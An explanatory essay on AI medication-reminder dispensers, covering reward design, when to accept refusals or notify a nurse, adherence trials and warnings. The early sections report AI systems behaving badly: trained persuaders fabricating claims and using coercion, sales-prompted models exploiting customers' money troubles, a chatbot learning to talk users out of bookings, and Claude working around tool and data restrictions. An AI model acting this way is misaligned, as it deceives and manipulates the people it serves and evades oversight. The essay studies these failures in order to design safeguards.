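The users were simulated, the model is now old, and the researchers conceded that their smoking scenario was unrealistic because it assumed that people who took the harmful step would enjoy it. A thumbs up is also different from compliance. Compliance is probably worse to train on, because a patient who feels bullied but swallows the tablet counts as a success, while a user who feels bullied can give a thumbs down.

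*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that matches the dispenser more closely. It used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade the juror to convict. It was supposed to rely on a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

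After training, the prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's belief in the case by 0.86 instead of 0.49. But it also used over 25% more kinds of misleading or coercive strategies per trial, and its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training against a neutral juror, it made something up in 73% of trials, and after training against a stubborn one, it did so in nearly all of them. This is a bad sign for the dispenser, whose hardest cases are people who have already said no. The habit also spread to conversations outside the courtroom, including one with a nutritionist advising a patient.

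Asking the model whether its claims were true would not have been a reliable check. As training went on, its inventions became more obvious, but it became worse at recognising them, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of what looked like lying was therefore closer to confusion, though the woman in the kitchen would be misinformed either way.

### The cost in accuracy when the listeners are people

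The juror was a machine, and people may respond differently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which 19 language models tried to change people's minds about political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, assessed 466,769 of the models' claims.

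To make some of the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With open-source models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The persuasion gain was only about 0.63 points for models that large companies had already trained extensively.

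That loss of accuracy is modest, but it grew when the researchers combined everything that made the AI more persuasive. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. It made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Someone talking to it would hear six or seven inaccurate claims, instead of about one.

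Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, and their accuracy fell as they did so. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the Old Bailey experiment, by contrast, trials with invented claims tended to produce larger shifts in belief. The UK result is the better guide to how people react, although it concerns political opinions rather than tablets. It suggests that a dispenser could give up false claims with little loss of adherence. Guilt may be harder to give up, since a guilt trip needn't contain any false claims for a fact-checker to catch.

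A company can also get some of this behaviour without training on outcomes. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a sales goal in instructions that the customer couldn't see. The goal was always to promote the option that the model wouldn't otherwise have recommended. One airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the voucher, citing the customer's tight budget. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

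### Rewarding the attempt

The manufacturer could instead reward the dispenser for making a good attempt, whatever the woman decides. This turns a duty of effort into a training signal and removes the advantage that guilt had in the example. A person or another AI would score each message against something like the five tests in the previous section.

Scoring the attempt separately makes sense because you can tell little from results about how a system got them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often models used manipulative tactics separately from whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Jiang and colleagues, summarising that work, report that among 10,101 participants a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well it manipulated. A hospital therefore can't tell from adherence figures alone whether its dispenser is behaving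 well or badly.

The weakness of judging the attempt is that an attempt can look excellent and achieve nothing. A dispenser could get full marks for giving a balanced explanation every morning when nobody is in the kitchen. The software is also now trained to win the judge's approval, and judges have blind spots too. One advantage, Williams and colleagues point out, is that a model usually has no information about the particular person grading it. It can exploit weaknesses that graders share, but not an individual grader's weaknesses, such as loneliness.

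### Ruling out certain means

Another approach is to keep the outcome reward but forbid some ways of earning it, as the fixed constraint did for Wilson's robot. Telling the model to be honest isn't enough. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and such misbehaviour appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

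Williams and colleagues then tried a stricter method, in which another model read the training conversations and removed the harmful ones so that the chatbot wouldn't learn from them. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This kept users happy, and the filter mostly missed it. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it raised the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those higher scores may be worse than no improvement, because a hospital might rely on them.

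A tighter constraint would let the dispenser choose only from messages that clinicians had approved. It could no longer invent facts about strokes, but it would still control when and how often it gave each message. Training might teach it to mention the wedding just after the woman's daughter has rung, so the limits would have to cover timing and repetition as well as content.

Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, training on a few clean examples, and penalties for misleading and coercive strategies. The combination brought their small models to about the same balance of persuasiveness and good conduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Training a model only to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it persuade more honestly.

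### Giving no credit for results gained the wrong way

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate, which would reduce the need to detect manipulation. They use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, which might include a person's political beliefs. Their agent earns rewards for its results, but not for anything it gains by changing the delicate state.

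They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every reward as if the person had stayed put. The short path then earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person away, so the agent takes the long path.

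More generally, the method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would under some default action. For the dispenser, the delicate state could be how guilty the woman feels, and the default could be the honest message. The manufacturer would estimate how many patients would take their tablet after the guilt-inducing message if it made them feel no guiltier than the honest one. If guilt explains all of the message's advantage, its score falls from 72% to 60%. The dispenser then gains nothing by using guilt, and the manufacturer doesn't need a detector.

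That estimate is hard to make because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Designers also need a simulation or further assumptions. A dispenser talks to the same woman for months, and nobody has a good simulation of how she would respond over that time, so its designers would have to rely on assumptions.

Removing the incentive to change something also doesn't stop it from changing. The researchers tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the system's accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Similarly, a dispenser that mentions strokes only to inform people may still frighten some of them.

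A further gap is that an agent can still exploit a condition it has no incentive to cause. If the person in the ice cream example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. That is sensible enough for ice cream. But if the woman's daughter has already made her feel guilty, the dispenser could benefit from choosing words that work well on guilty people, even though it would have no incentive to add to the guilt. The assistants in Jiang and colleagues' study did something similar when they exploited money troubles they hadn't caused.

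The biggest difficulty is that designers must decide what to call delicate before the method is useful. Almost everything a dispenser says, including an honest statement of risk, works by changing what someone believes or feels. If the designers treat the woman's whole state of mind as delicate, the dispenser gets no credit for informing her. If they treat her guilt as delicate but not her understanding, they have to draw the line between manipulation and persuasion themselves, and philosophers have not agreed on where it lies.

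### Asking people afterwards

The manufacturer could also ask the woman some weeks later whether she is glad the dispenser spoke to her the way it did, and base the reward on her answer. This gives her own judgement more weight than the other remedies do. It also allows for people who are annoyed at the time but grateful later.

An AI that influences someone for months can change what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shapes a user's wishes to suit its own objectives while seeming to serve them. A woman whose pill dispenser has told her all year that missing a tablet lets everyone down may come to believe it, and sincerely thank the dispenser for its firmness. People can also fail to notice that a system has steered them. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment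 by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

Someone independent could explain to the woman how the messages worked before asking what she thought of them. The hospital could also compare her answer with what she said she wanted on the day the dispenser arrived. An earlier proposal that Farquhar and colleagues discuss goes further by freezing a model of the person's preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing what the person wants. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a woman whose tablets have started to make her dizzy shouldn't be held to the preferences she had in January.

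Later endorsement seems largely untested as a training reward, and it would probably be more useful as an audit. If the hospital collects the answers but keeps them out of training, the software never learns how to make patients grateful, and the answers remain reasonably good evidence of how it treats patients.

### Getting the result without the person

So far, the dispenser has needed the woman's cooperation to earn its reward. A system with more access might not need it. If the dispenser can open its own drawer and tip the tablet into a waste tray, it can record a dose that nobody swallowed. If it can send email, it could write to her in the doctor's name. Either would earn the same reward of 1 as an honest reminder.

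There is recent evidence that capable models sometimes get round limits in this way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude bypassed restrictions on its tools or on access to data, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation for most of this behaviour, "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and said it was changing Claude's training. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company also cut off web access in all its internal tests.

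Claude wasn't trying to persuade a reluctant person in these cases, so they are only indirect evidence about dispensers. But a patient's refusal is also a restriction that blocks a system's task, and a system that tends to work around restrictions could try to work around a refusal too. The simplest protection is to limit what the dispenser can do. It can't impersonate a doctor by email if it has no email access, and it can't falsely record a dose if a separate device counts the doses.

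Changing the reward can also help. In the invented example, suppose that a workaround after a refusal gets the tablet taken 20% of the time, staff catch one workaround in ten, and the penalty is 1. The workaround earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average, while stopping earns nothing. If an honestly recorded refusal earns 0.6 instead, a successful workaround is worth only 0.4 more than stopping. It succeeds a fifth of the time, so the average gain is 0.08, which is less than the expected penalty of 0.1.

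Crediting refusals also reduces guilt's advantage over the honest message from 0.12 to 0.048, so if a detector catches 30% of guilt trips, the penalty needs to be just over 0.16 rather than 0.4. If a refusal earned the full 1, guilt would have no advantage, but the dispenser would have no reason to explain anything to the patient. It could even earn the full 1 by recording refusals from patients it had never asked, so the hospital would need to call some of them to check.

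## Medication reminders: when to repeat, accept a refusal or notify someone

When the woman says she won't take her tablet, the dispenser can ask again later, accept her answer or tell the nurse. EthEl, the research prototype mentioned earlier, chose between these options with simple arithmetic. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, described it in 2007. Current language models can do far more, but anyone can check EthEl's choices by hand, and a newer reminder system would face most of the same problems.

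### What EthEl works from

A doctor gives EthEl five pieces of information about a dose:

- the time it is due
- the most harm that missing it could do (for example none, some or considerable)
- how many hours that harm would take to occur
- the most good that taking it could do
- how many hours it would take to lose that good

EthEl then compares reminding the patient with staying silent and, if she disregards a reminder, compares notifying the overseer with not notifying. Each action has a score for each of three duties: preventing harm, benefiting the patient, and respecting her autonomy, meaning her control over her own decisions. A score of −2 means the action seriously violates the duty, and +2 means it satisfies the duty as fully as possible.

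The scores for harm and benefit change with time. Just after the dose is due, not reminding the patient does her almost no harm. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for reminding and lowers those for not reminding, at a rate that depends on the doctor's figures. Once the scores meet a rule for reminding, it reminds her. If she disregards the reminder, the scores for notifying and not notifying someone move apart in the same way until they meet the rule for notifying.

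### How a program learned the rule

The rule came from MedEthEx, an earlier system that advised health workers. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) applied MedEthEx to a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 if she believes it isn't. For a refusal to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand enough about the medical situation and what is likely to happen without the treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner obstacles, such as pain or irrational fear.

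In this dilemma, preventable harm and possible benefit each have three levels and autonomy has two, so there are 18 possible cases. The researchers trained a program on four of them. They took the right answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. The last three columns show how many points the right answer is ahead (+) or behind (−) on each duty.

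| The refusal | Right answer | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| A man with incurable cancer is convinced he is cured, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
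| A patient, probably depressed, refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has blighted his life | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program searched for conditions that fitted these answers and excluded their opposites. It found four, and one action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

- It is ahead by at least 3 points on autonomy.
- It is ahead by at least 1 on harm, and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
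- It is ahead by at least 3 on benefit, and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

The rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The rule gave the answers the ethicists expected in the other 14 cases. Under it, the health worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals, including fatal ones, and challenges seven of the other nine. She accepts the remaining two because they would do no harm and deprive the patient of a modest benefit at most.

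Getting all 14 cases right is less impressive than it sounds, because the cases differ in only three numbers and the team's own ethicist helped decide the correct answers. But the rule is short enough that a doctor can read it and challenge it.

### Two drugs

Suppose a patient has two tablets due at 8:00, one for her heart and one to ease stiff joints. Missing the heart tablet could do considerable harm within four hours. If she misses the joint tablet, she loses its modest benefit for those four hours but comes to no harm.

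We can work out what EthEl would do if we assume that the scores change linearly and can be fractions, and that the scores for notifying start from zero when the patient ignores a reminder. We also assume that reminding and notifying each score −1 for autonomy, and that leaving her alone scores +1, as it would if her refusal were not fully autonomous.

"Considerable" harm is worth 2 points, so the heart tablet's harm score changes by half a point an hour. After one hour, reminding scores +0.5 for harm and silence scores −0.5. Reminding is then 1 point ahead on harm and 2 behind on autonomy, which is just enough for EthEl to remind the patient at 9:00. If she ignores the reminder, notifying the overseer has the same lead by 10:00, so EthEl does that, two hours before the worst of the harm.

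The joint tablet's benefit is worth only 1 point. By noon, reminding is 2 points ahead on benefit, but the rule requires a lead of 3. EthEl therefore never reminds her to take this tablet or notifies anyone about it. Not notifying anyone seems right, but she might have been glad of a reminder. The reminder about the heart tablet also came an hour late. Both problems arise because the program learned the rule from cases in which patients had already refused. The rule therefore treats even a first reminder as a challenge to the patient's decision, when she may have forgotten.

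EthEl's timing depends on the assumption that harm rises in a straight line. Some drugs keep protecting a patient for a while after a missed dose and then stop quite suddenly. If the heart tablet's harm score rose with the square of the time instead, the same five pieces of information from the doctor would lead EthEl to remind her at 10:00 and notify the overseer at noon, just as the harm reached its maximum.

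Those inputs also cover only one dose at a time. Missing one blood-pressure tablet does almost no harm within hours, so EthEl could accept the woman's refusal every morning for a month, even though a month without treatment is a real risk.

### Later versions

The Andersons later adapted their approach for Nao, a small humanoid robot. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows how the robot scores six actions when a reminder is due. The table leaves out two duties, concerning interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0.

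| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for use | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient about a comfort drug because reminding no longer carries an autonomy penalty. Warning carries a penalty of 1 point and notifying a penalty of 2, so notifying needs a stronger justification. The robot also records whether the patient has ignored a warning, so it can warn her before telling anyone else.

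The size of these penalties is debatable. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues did not use the autonomy score of −2 because the health worker in their dilemma never forced treatment on anyone. The later table gives that score to telling a nurse.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a care-home robot reminding a resident to take a drug that would make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he'll take it later, so the robot accepts the delay. By the second reminder, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug, according to his doctor. He ignores this reminder. The robot explains why it can't accept another delay and, when he still doesn't respond, tells a nurse.

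The robot sensibly repeats itself because the stakes have risen, and gives the man a reason before it involves anyone else. But it should treat his two responses differently. He made a choice when he said "later", but his silence may have meant that he was ignoring the robot, was unwell or hadn't heard. Silence is a better reason to check on someone than a clear refusal is, and checking is less likely to override a decision he has made.

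### What the system can't tell about a refusal

The learned rule depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous. In MedEthEx, a health worker supplied that judgement by answering questions about the patient. EthEl has no equivalent. The doctor's five inputs describe the drug and its timing, but not the patient's capacity (her ability to understand and weigh the decision). The later robot registers ten things, including a low battery, a refused medicine and a patient who has stayed still for too long, but none measures capacity either.

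Someone therefore has to fix the autonomy score in advance, and neither value works well. If accepting a refusal always scores +2, notifying is always 3 points behind on autonomy. None of the rule's four conditions allows notifying at that gap, so EthEl would never notify anyone, even about a confused patient refusing a drug he needs to survive. If accepting always scores +1, as in the example above, EthEl treats every refusal as defective, and the woman who has thought about her dizziness and decided against the tablet gets the same score as a man with dementia who believes his tablets are poison.

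Anderson and Anderson's later rule favours notifying someone whenever that scores at least 1 point better on harm or 3 points better on benefit, however much worse it scores on autonomy. Under this rule, a robot would report a competent patient's carefully considered refusal of a life-prolonging drug. That may be acceptable if the nurse only talks to the patient, but it departs from the 2006 rule, which required the health worker to accept such a refusal as final.

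A sixth input could record the doctor's assessment of the patient's capacity. It would help with patients whose condition is stable, but not with those whose capacity fluctuates. A system with a language model could also ask the patient what the tablet is for and why she doesn't want it. Her answers might reveal a misunderstanding, such as a belief that she is cured. However, how fluently she answers is not a reliable sign of whether she is confused.

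It would be safer for the dispenser to treat worrying answers as a reason to notify someone who can assess her properly, so that it doesn't have to decide whether her refusal is valid. The drawback is that it will more often report people who sound confused, perhaps because they are tired or speaking a second language.

### Does telling someone violate her autonomy?

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim reject the assumption that notifying an overseer violates the patient's autonomy. They discuss one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient doesn't want to take a drug that would make him a little more comfortable. The Andersons conclude that the system should not notify anyone, because the patient's autonomy outweighs the small benefit.

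Hooker and Kim's argument starts from a theory of action in which people act for reasons, so every action fits a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, I will do this". Someone violates another person's autonomy by interfering with such a plan. Suppose you plan to cross the street to catch a bus once no cars are coming. I interfere with your plan if I pull you back when the road is clear, but not if I pull you back from a car you hadn't noticed, because your plan never included crossing in front of a car.

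By this test, a message to the overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy. He may prefer that the overseer not know, but Hooker and Kim point out that a preference isn't a plan of action. He may also plan not to tell the overseer himself, but the message doesn't stop him from keeping quiet.

They then consider a harder case, in which the institution withdraws some of the patient's privileges after a report. If he was planning to use those privileges, the report interferes with his plan, unless he gave informed consent to the arrangement beforehand. If he did, any coherent plan he makes includes a condition, such as "I'll go out this afternoon, provided I've taken my medicine". Cancelling the outing if he hasn't taken it is consistent with that plan.

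Hooker and Kim set demanding conditions for this consent. Staff must make sure that the patient understands the consequences, perhaps by talking them through instead of handing over a pile of papers. The patient must also have realistic alternatives to agreeing. A hospital that lends its dispenser only to people who accept reporting may fail this condition if the woman has no other way to manage her medicines at home. It would do better to lend her the dispenser with reporting switched off.

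The best reply to Hooker and Kim is that a report can wrong someone without interfering with her plans. Her refusal to take her tablets is private medical information, and she may reasonably want to choose who has it and to hear the doctor's opinion before anyone else does. A report can also disrupt her plans. She may have meant to describe her dizziness in her own words at next week's appointment, but if a report is sent today, the doctor gets the machine's version first.

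Reporting can also damage a patient's trust and make later reports less accurate. A patient who learns that the AI reports every refusal to the nurse can take the tablet out of the drawer and throw it away. The record then shows that she took every dose, and the doctor has no reason to review her prescription.

This creates a difficulty for Hooker and Kim under one of their own principles, that the reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Lying for convenience fails because nobody would believe anyone if everyone did it. Reporting every trivial refusal might fail similarly, because patients would learn to hide their refusals and there would be little left to report. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying passes this test, but whether it does depends on how many patients would start hiding tablets, which is a question for research.

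Their argument also implies, though they don't say so, that the system should notify a nurse whenever an aching patient refuses a painkiller. Another of their principles requires the system to choose, from the options that are otherwise ethical, the one with the greatest expected benefit, and they assume that notifying produces slightly more benefit in the comfort-drug case.

Hooker and Kim are right that telling a nurse doesn't override a refusal, and giving it the score that an earlier scale reserved for forced treatment exaggerates its seriousness. But telling a nurse does reduce the patient's privacy and trust, and it takes up the nurse's time. These effects justify not reporting small matters, even when reporting them would violate nobody's autonomy.

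### A threshold for notifying

A general rule can weigh those costs directly. The system should notify someone when

p × s × e > c

Here p is the probability that the refusal will lead to harm if nobody steps in, s is the size of that harm, e is the chance that notifying someone will prevent the harm, and c is the harm that notifying itself does. The rule works for any drug, as long as s and c are in the same units.

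Take the woman's blood-pressure tablets, with invented figures. Let the cost of one notification be 1 unit, and suppose that a stroke is 10,000 times as bad. Each missed tablet adds 1 in 20,000 to her chance of a stroke, and a call from the nurse solves the problem a quarter of the time. After one missed tablet, notifying is worth

1/20,000 × 10,000 × 1/4 = 0.125

which is far below the cost of 1. After eight missed tablets it is worth exactly 1, and after nine it is worth 1.125. The dispenser should therefore accept eight refusals and notify the nurse after the ninth. EthEl, which considered each dose separately, would not have reached that point.

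The answer is sensitive to e, the chance that the nurse's call solves the problem. If e were 70%, the third missed tablet would be enough to justify a report. Because e depends on why the woman is refusing, it is worth asking her. If the tablet makes her dizzy, a doctor can lower the dose or change the drug, so a report has a good chance of helping. If she discussed the tablets with her doctor last week and decided against them, another report will probably achieve nothing, and the dispenser should accept her decision. A considered refusal therefore counts against notifying someone, without the system having to measure her capacity to decide. Signs of confusion count in favour, because a person may be able to clear up a misunderstanding.

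The loss from missing a tablet that only provides comfort may be smaller than the harm done by notifying someone. In that case the dispenser should never notify anyone, even if the loss is certain, because p and e can't be greater than 1.

If a hospital applies the formula carelessly, a nurse who frightens the woman into taking her tablets raises e, because that prevents the harm. The hospital should count only the harm prevented by honest conversation and changes of treatment. The burden of notifying also varies, because unnecessary messages lead to alert fatigue. Somebody has to decide how to weigh privacy against strokes. The woman can help by saying, when the dispenser arrives, how readily she wants it to contact the nurse.

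### Does reminding people again help?

A large trial in 2026 tested whether a second medication reminder is worth sending. Drug Topics' *Digital Outreach Improves Statin Adherence in High-Risk Patients* (2026) reports that the trial included 20,604 adults who had, or were at high risk of, disease caused by clogged arteries and weren't regularly taking their statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). Within 14 days of a first message, 14.4% had refilled their prescription, compared with 12.0% of those who received only the usual communication. Among people who ignored the first message, a second one raised refills from 10.4% to 13%. Changing the type of message for the second attempt, such as from text to email, made no detectable difference.

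So each message produced roughly one extra refill for every 40 recipients, and the second did about as well as the first. That supports repeating a reminder once when someone hasn't responded, since messages cost little. The trial can't show what happens after a fifth message or after a clear refusal. Someone who ignores a text may have forgotten it, but the woman in the kitchen heard the question and said no.

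After the second message, 87% of those who had ignored the first still hadn't refilled their prescription. In an editorial quoted by the medical reference service Epocrates, the cardiologist Luke Laffin doubts that cheap outreach of any kind can produce lasting improvement in such patients. He suggests that long-acting drugs may suit them better. One of these, inclisiran, is injected twice a year, so a patient would have two occasions a year to refuse it instead of 365. Offering her a different treatment may help her more than improving the reminder.

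### What medication chatbots achieve

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence*, pooled six randomised trials among people with chronic diseases. On average, the chatbots improved adherence by 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.22), a medium effect. But results varied so much between trials that the average is a poor guide. I², which estimates how much of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%.

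The effect was large (1.23) in the two shorter interventions but only 0.45 in the four that lasted six months or more. The interval for those four ran from −0.10 to 1.00, so they may have had no benefit. These longer trials matter more for a woman who will need her tablets for years.

The largest trial by far had one of the least encouraging results. In *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, Ho, Glorioso and colleagues studied 9,501 patients in Colorado who were at least a week late in refilling a prescription for a heart or related condition. They randomly assigned the patients to receive plain text reminders, reminders that used behavioural nudges, the nudges together with a chatbot that asked about common obstacles, or usual care.

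Chen and colleagues analysed results for 4,640 patients in the chatbot and usual-care groups. Over a year, patients with the chatbot had their medicine available on 63.0% of days, against 60.6% with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for making three comparisons. The chatbot also did not reduce emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

At three months, the groups that received messages had been about five percentage points ahead. Ho and colleagues made that comparison only after seeing the main results, but it suggests that reminders help at first and that their effect then fades. Plain reminders, with 62.0% of days covered, did about as well as the nudges and the chatbot. A hospital that limits its dispenser to plain, honest reminders may therefore lose very little.

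The evidence is weaker still for people the woman's age. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (Cheng, Huang and Tian, 2026) reviewed 19 trials, which did not establish a reduction in hospital stays or deaths. Only three measured adherence in a comparable way, and their results varied too much to pool, ranging from −0.28 to 1.89 standard deviations. The negative result came from the only system of the three that the review classed as AI.

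### What happened after a missed dose

The trials differed in what the system or staff did when something went wrong. The table covers the seven studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, including one without a comparison group. The last row is a trial reported in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025). Atrial fibrillation is a heart-rhythm disorder.

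| Patients and length of trial | Adherence with the system, then with usual care | Response to missed doses or severe symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 28 stroke patients on blood thinners, 12 weeks | 97.2%, 90.6% (pill counts) | The app checked visually that patients took each dose and alerted clinic staff if one was late or missed |
| 40 patients taking a cancer drug at home, 12 weeks | 71.8% (self-reported), no comparison | Staff checked the chats daily and passed severe symptoms to the cancer team |
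| 439 adults with high blood pressure, 6 months | 83 of 220 adherent, 2 of 219 (pill counts) | Patients could contact a doctor at any hour |
| 262 chemotherapy patients, 6 months | 71.8%, 27.5% with moderate or high adherence | None reported |
| 85 people with type 2 diabetes, 6 months | 72.4%, 52% (questionnaire) | A specialist saw patients every three months |
| 182 adults prescribed statins, 12 months | 74.2%, 63.9% of days covered | Staff made safety calls every three months |
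| 4,640 adults late with refills, 12 months | 63.0%, 60.6% of days covered | The system sent up to five messages over ten days, and pharmacists answered questions |
| 103 people with atrial fibrillation, 6 months | No significant difference | A researcher rang within 24 to 48 hours of a worrying answer and arranged medical care if necessary |

These trials are weak evidence that chatbots work when a person is ready to step in. The stroke trial had the closest monitoring and very high adherence, while the large refill trial relied mostly on text messages. But the stroke trial compared only 15 patients with 13 over 12 weeks, and people may take more tablets simply because an app is monitoring them. The chemotherapy trial reported a very large improvement without describing any follow-up. Its results, like those of the diabetes trial, relied on patients' own reports.

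The blood-pressure trial is also hard to interpret because fewer than 1% of its comparison group counted as adherent, while the studies Chen and colleagues cite put adherence to blood-pressure treatment at between 27% and 40%. Either the standard was unusually strict or the comparison group was unusual, and either way the improvement may not be the same size elsewhere.

Trivedi and colleagues found no significant difference in adherence in their atrial fibrillation trial, even though it had a clear procedure for involving a person. The trial was too small to settle the matter, because they had planned to recruit 385 patients but stopped at 103 after another company bought their technology supplier.

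Recruitment may also explain part of the contrast. Ho and colleagues enrolled eligible patients unless they opted out, so their trial included many people who would not have volunteered to test a chatbot. Those people are more like the patients a hospital most wants to reach.

None of these trials compared a system that notifies someone with an otherwise identical system that doesn't, so e, the chance that notifying prevents the harm, is largely a guess. A hospital could estimate it by randomly selecting which patients the nurse calls among cases close to the threshold, where it is unclear whether a call is worthwhile.

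## Safety warnings that people can ignore

The dispenser could accept eight refusals before alerting a nurse, because one missed blood-pressure tablet does little harm. A driver who is falling asleep may have less than a minute before he crashes, so the alarm has time for only one or two attempts to get him to stop and rest.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

A warning works only if a person notices it, understands it, believes it, judges it relevant and acts on it. Researchers divide these steps slightly differently. For example, *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) separates deciding what to do from doing it. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* treats every stage as a possible bottleneck. The losses multiply, so if nine in ten people get through each of five steps,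 only 0.9⁵, or 59%, act. Making an alarm louder achieves little if people already hear it but don't believe it.

Getting noticed is the easiest step to improve. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends large bold print, strong contrast, colour and flashing lights. Placement matters too, and 98% of people noticed a warning on a filing cabinet they were about to use. Drivers should be looking at the road, so a sound suits them better than a dashboard light. In simulated driving, people responded better to the sound of skidding tyres or a long blast on a horn than to artificial tones, perhaps because they already knew what those sounds meant.

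To be understood, a warning should name the hazard, explain what could happen and tell people how to avoid it. Wogalter and colleagues prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to the less specific "You could be injured". Instructions should be specific too. When officials tell people to evacuate, some will go no further than the front yard, according to Mileti and Peek. The coffee-cup symbol that warns drowsy drivers on some dashboards is similarly vague. A car with a voice could tell the driver that he has drifted out of his lane three times and that there is a rest area in two miles.

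People are more likely to believe a warning if they trust its source and it agrees with the other warnings they hear. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to go. Of those who left, 83% blamed confusing and conflicting information. A bad warning can therefore cause the wrong action as well as inaction. Mileti and Peek advise officials to be open about uncertainty but definite about what people should do. A drowsiness alarm could do this by reporting erratic steering, which the driver can check, without stating that he is sleepy.

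A driver may believe that tired people crash and still think that he won't. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, people complied more when a warning included their name. People comply less when the activity is familiar, because they see less risk in things they do often. A man who has driven home tired a hundred times without an accident has a lot of misleading evidence that the alarm doesn't apply to him. People who have been injured by a product, or know someone who has, say they would take more care.

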